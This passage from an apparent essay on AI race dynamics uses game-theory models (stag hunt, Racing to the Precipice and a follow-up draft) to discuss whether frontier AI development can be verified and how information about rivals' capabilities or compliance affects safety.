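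A developer doesn't need perfect secrecy to accept inspections either. In the stag hunt, a developer's payoff is 4 higher under joint restraint than in a race, so a developer that was sure inspections would end the race should accept them even if leaks lowered its payoff by 3. Leaks are a stronger objection if the leaked methods help a rival sprint later, because inspections would then make breaking the agreement more attractive.

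### Is AI development unverifiable?

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, goes further and calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable". Nuclear weapons need large plants and detectable materials, whereas AI is software. Developers can copy a finished model instantly and train new ones in secret, and nobody can test for a dangerous ability until a system that might have it exists.

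Much of this is true of small projects, new ideas and copies of existing models. It is less convincing for the largest training runs, which need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Harack and colleagues agree that rules on computing were largely unverifiable in 2025, but they attribute this to a lack of equipment, while Dasdan considers verification impossible. For a slowdown in frontier development, Harack and colleagues' view is more plausible, though it would become less so if better algorithms let developers train dangerous systems on a few hundred chips.

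Inspectors can also check compliance without testing for dangerous abilities if the rule limits something measurable, such as the size of a training run. The hard part is then choosing a limit that tracks the danger, and Anthropic's recent progress shows how quickly the size of training runs can become a poor guide to it.

Dasdan's conclusion also depends on the claim that racing is best whatever rivals do. But the same paper argues that winning a rushed race would have negative expected value for the winner, because the winner would probably deploy an unsafe system. If that is also true of a developer that races alone, it does better to hold back when its rivals do, and the game is a stag hunt. Verification could then work even if it were far from perfect.

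### When information makes a race worse

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) that a race can become more dangerous when developers know each other's capabilities. In their model, each developer has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety. The developer with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its system avoids disaster.

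Suppose two developers each have a capability that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4, and each chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A developer gets 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, and 0 otherwise. If both capabilities are public and one developer leads by 0.1, it can set its safety no higher than 0.1, because otherwise the rival could overtake it by cutting safety. The chance of disaster is then 90%. A developer that leads by 1 or more can be completely safe and still win. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is 23%.

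If each developer knows only its own capability, its best plan is to set safety at half its capability, up to the maximum of 1. The average chance of disaster falls to 8%. A highly capable developer stays safe because it expects to be well ahead and doesn't find out when a rival is close behind. The effect depends on how much capability varies. If capability ranges only from 0 to 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% whether or not capabilities are public.

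*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, shows that this result depends on the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. In its model, luck also affects the outcome, so a developer gains less by cutting safety. Public information still makes close rivals compete harder, but it also shows other developers that they are far apart and have room to be careful. Unless small leads are highly decisive, the second effect is usually larger, and public information makes the race safer.

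They also point to the Manhattan Project, in which some physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The United States pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany's bomb program had got. Knowing that its rival was weak might have allowed it to be more cautious, although the project continued to take unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

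These models concern information about how good a developer's systems are. Information about whether a developer is keeping within a limit has a different effect. In a stag hunt, proof that rivals are keeping within the limit removes the reason for defensive investment, while news that two rivals are nearly level may strengthen it. Other companies learned from METR's November findings that Anthropic had several unreleased models and was improving them twice as fast as before. This information was valuable to the public and governments, but it gave a fearful competitor another reason to hurry.

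Inspectors can confirm that a developer is keeping a commitment without revealing much about its models if they answer only narrow questions. For example, METR's researchers at Anthropic could probably confirm whether the company is keeping its promise not to start pretraining its next model before January. Rivals would learn almost nothing from a yes or no about how good that model will be.
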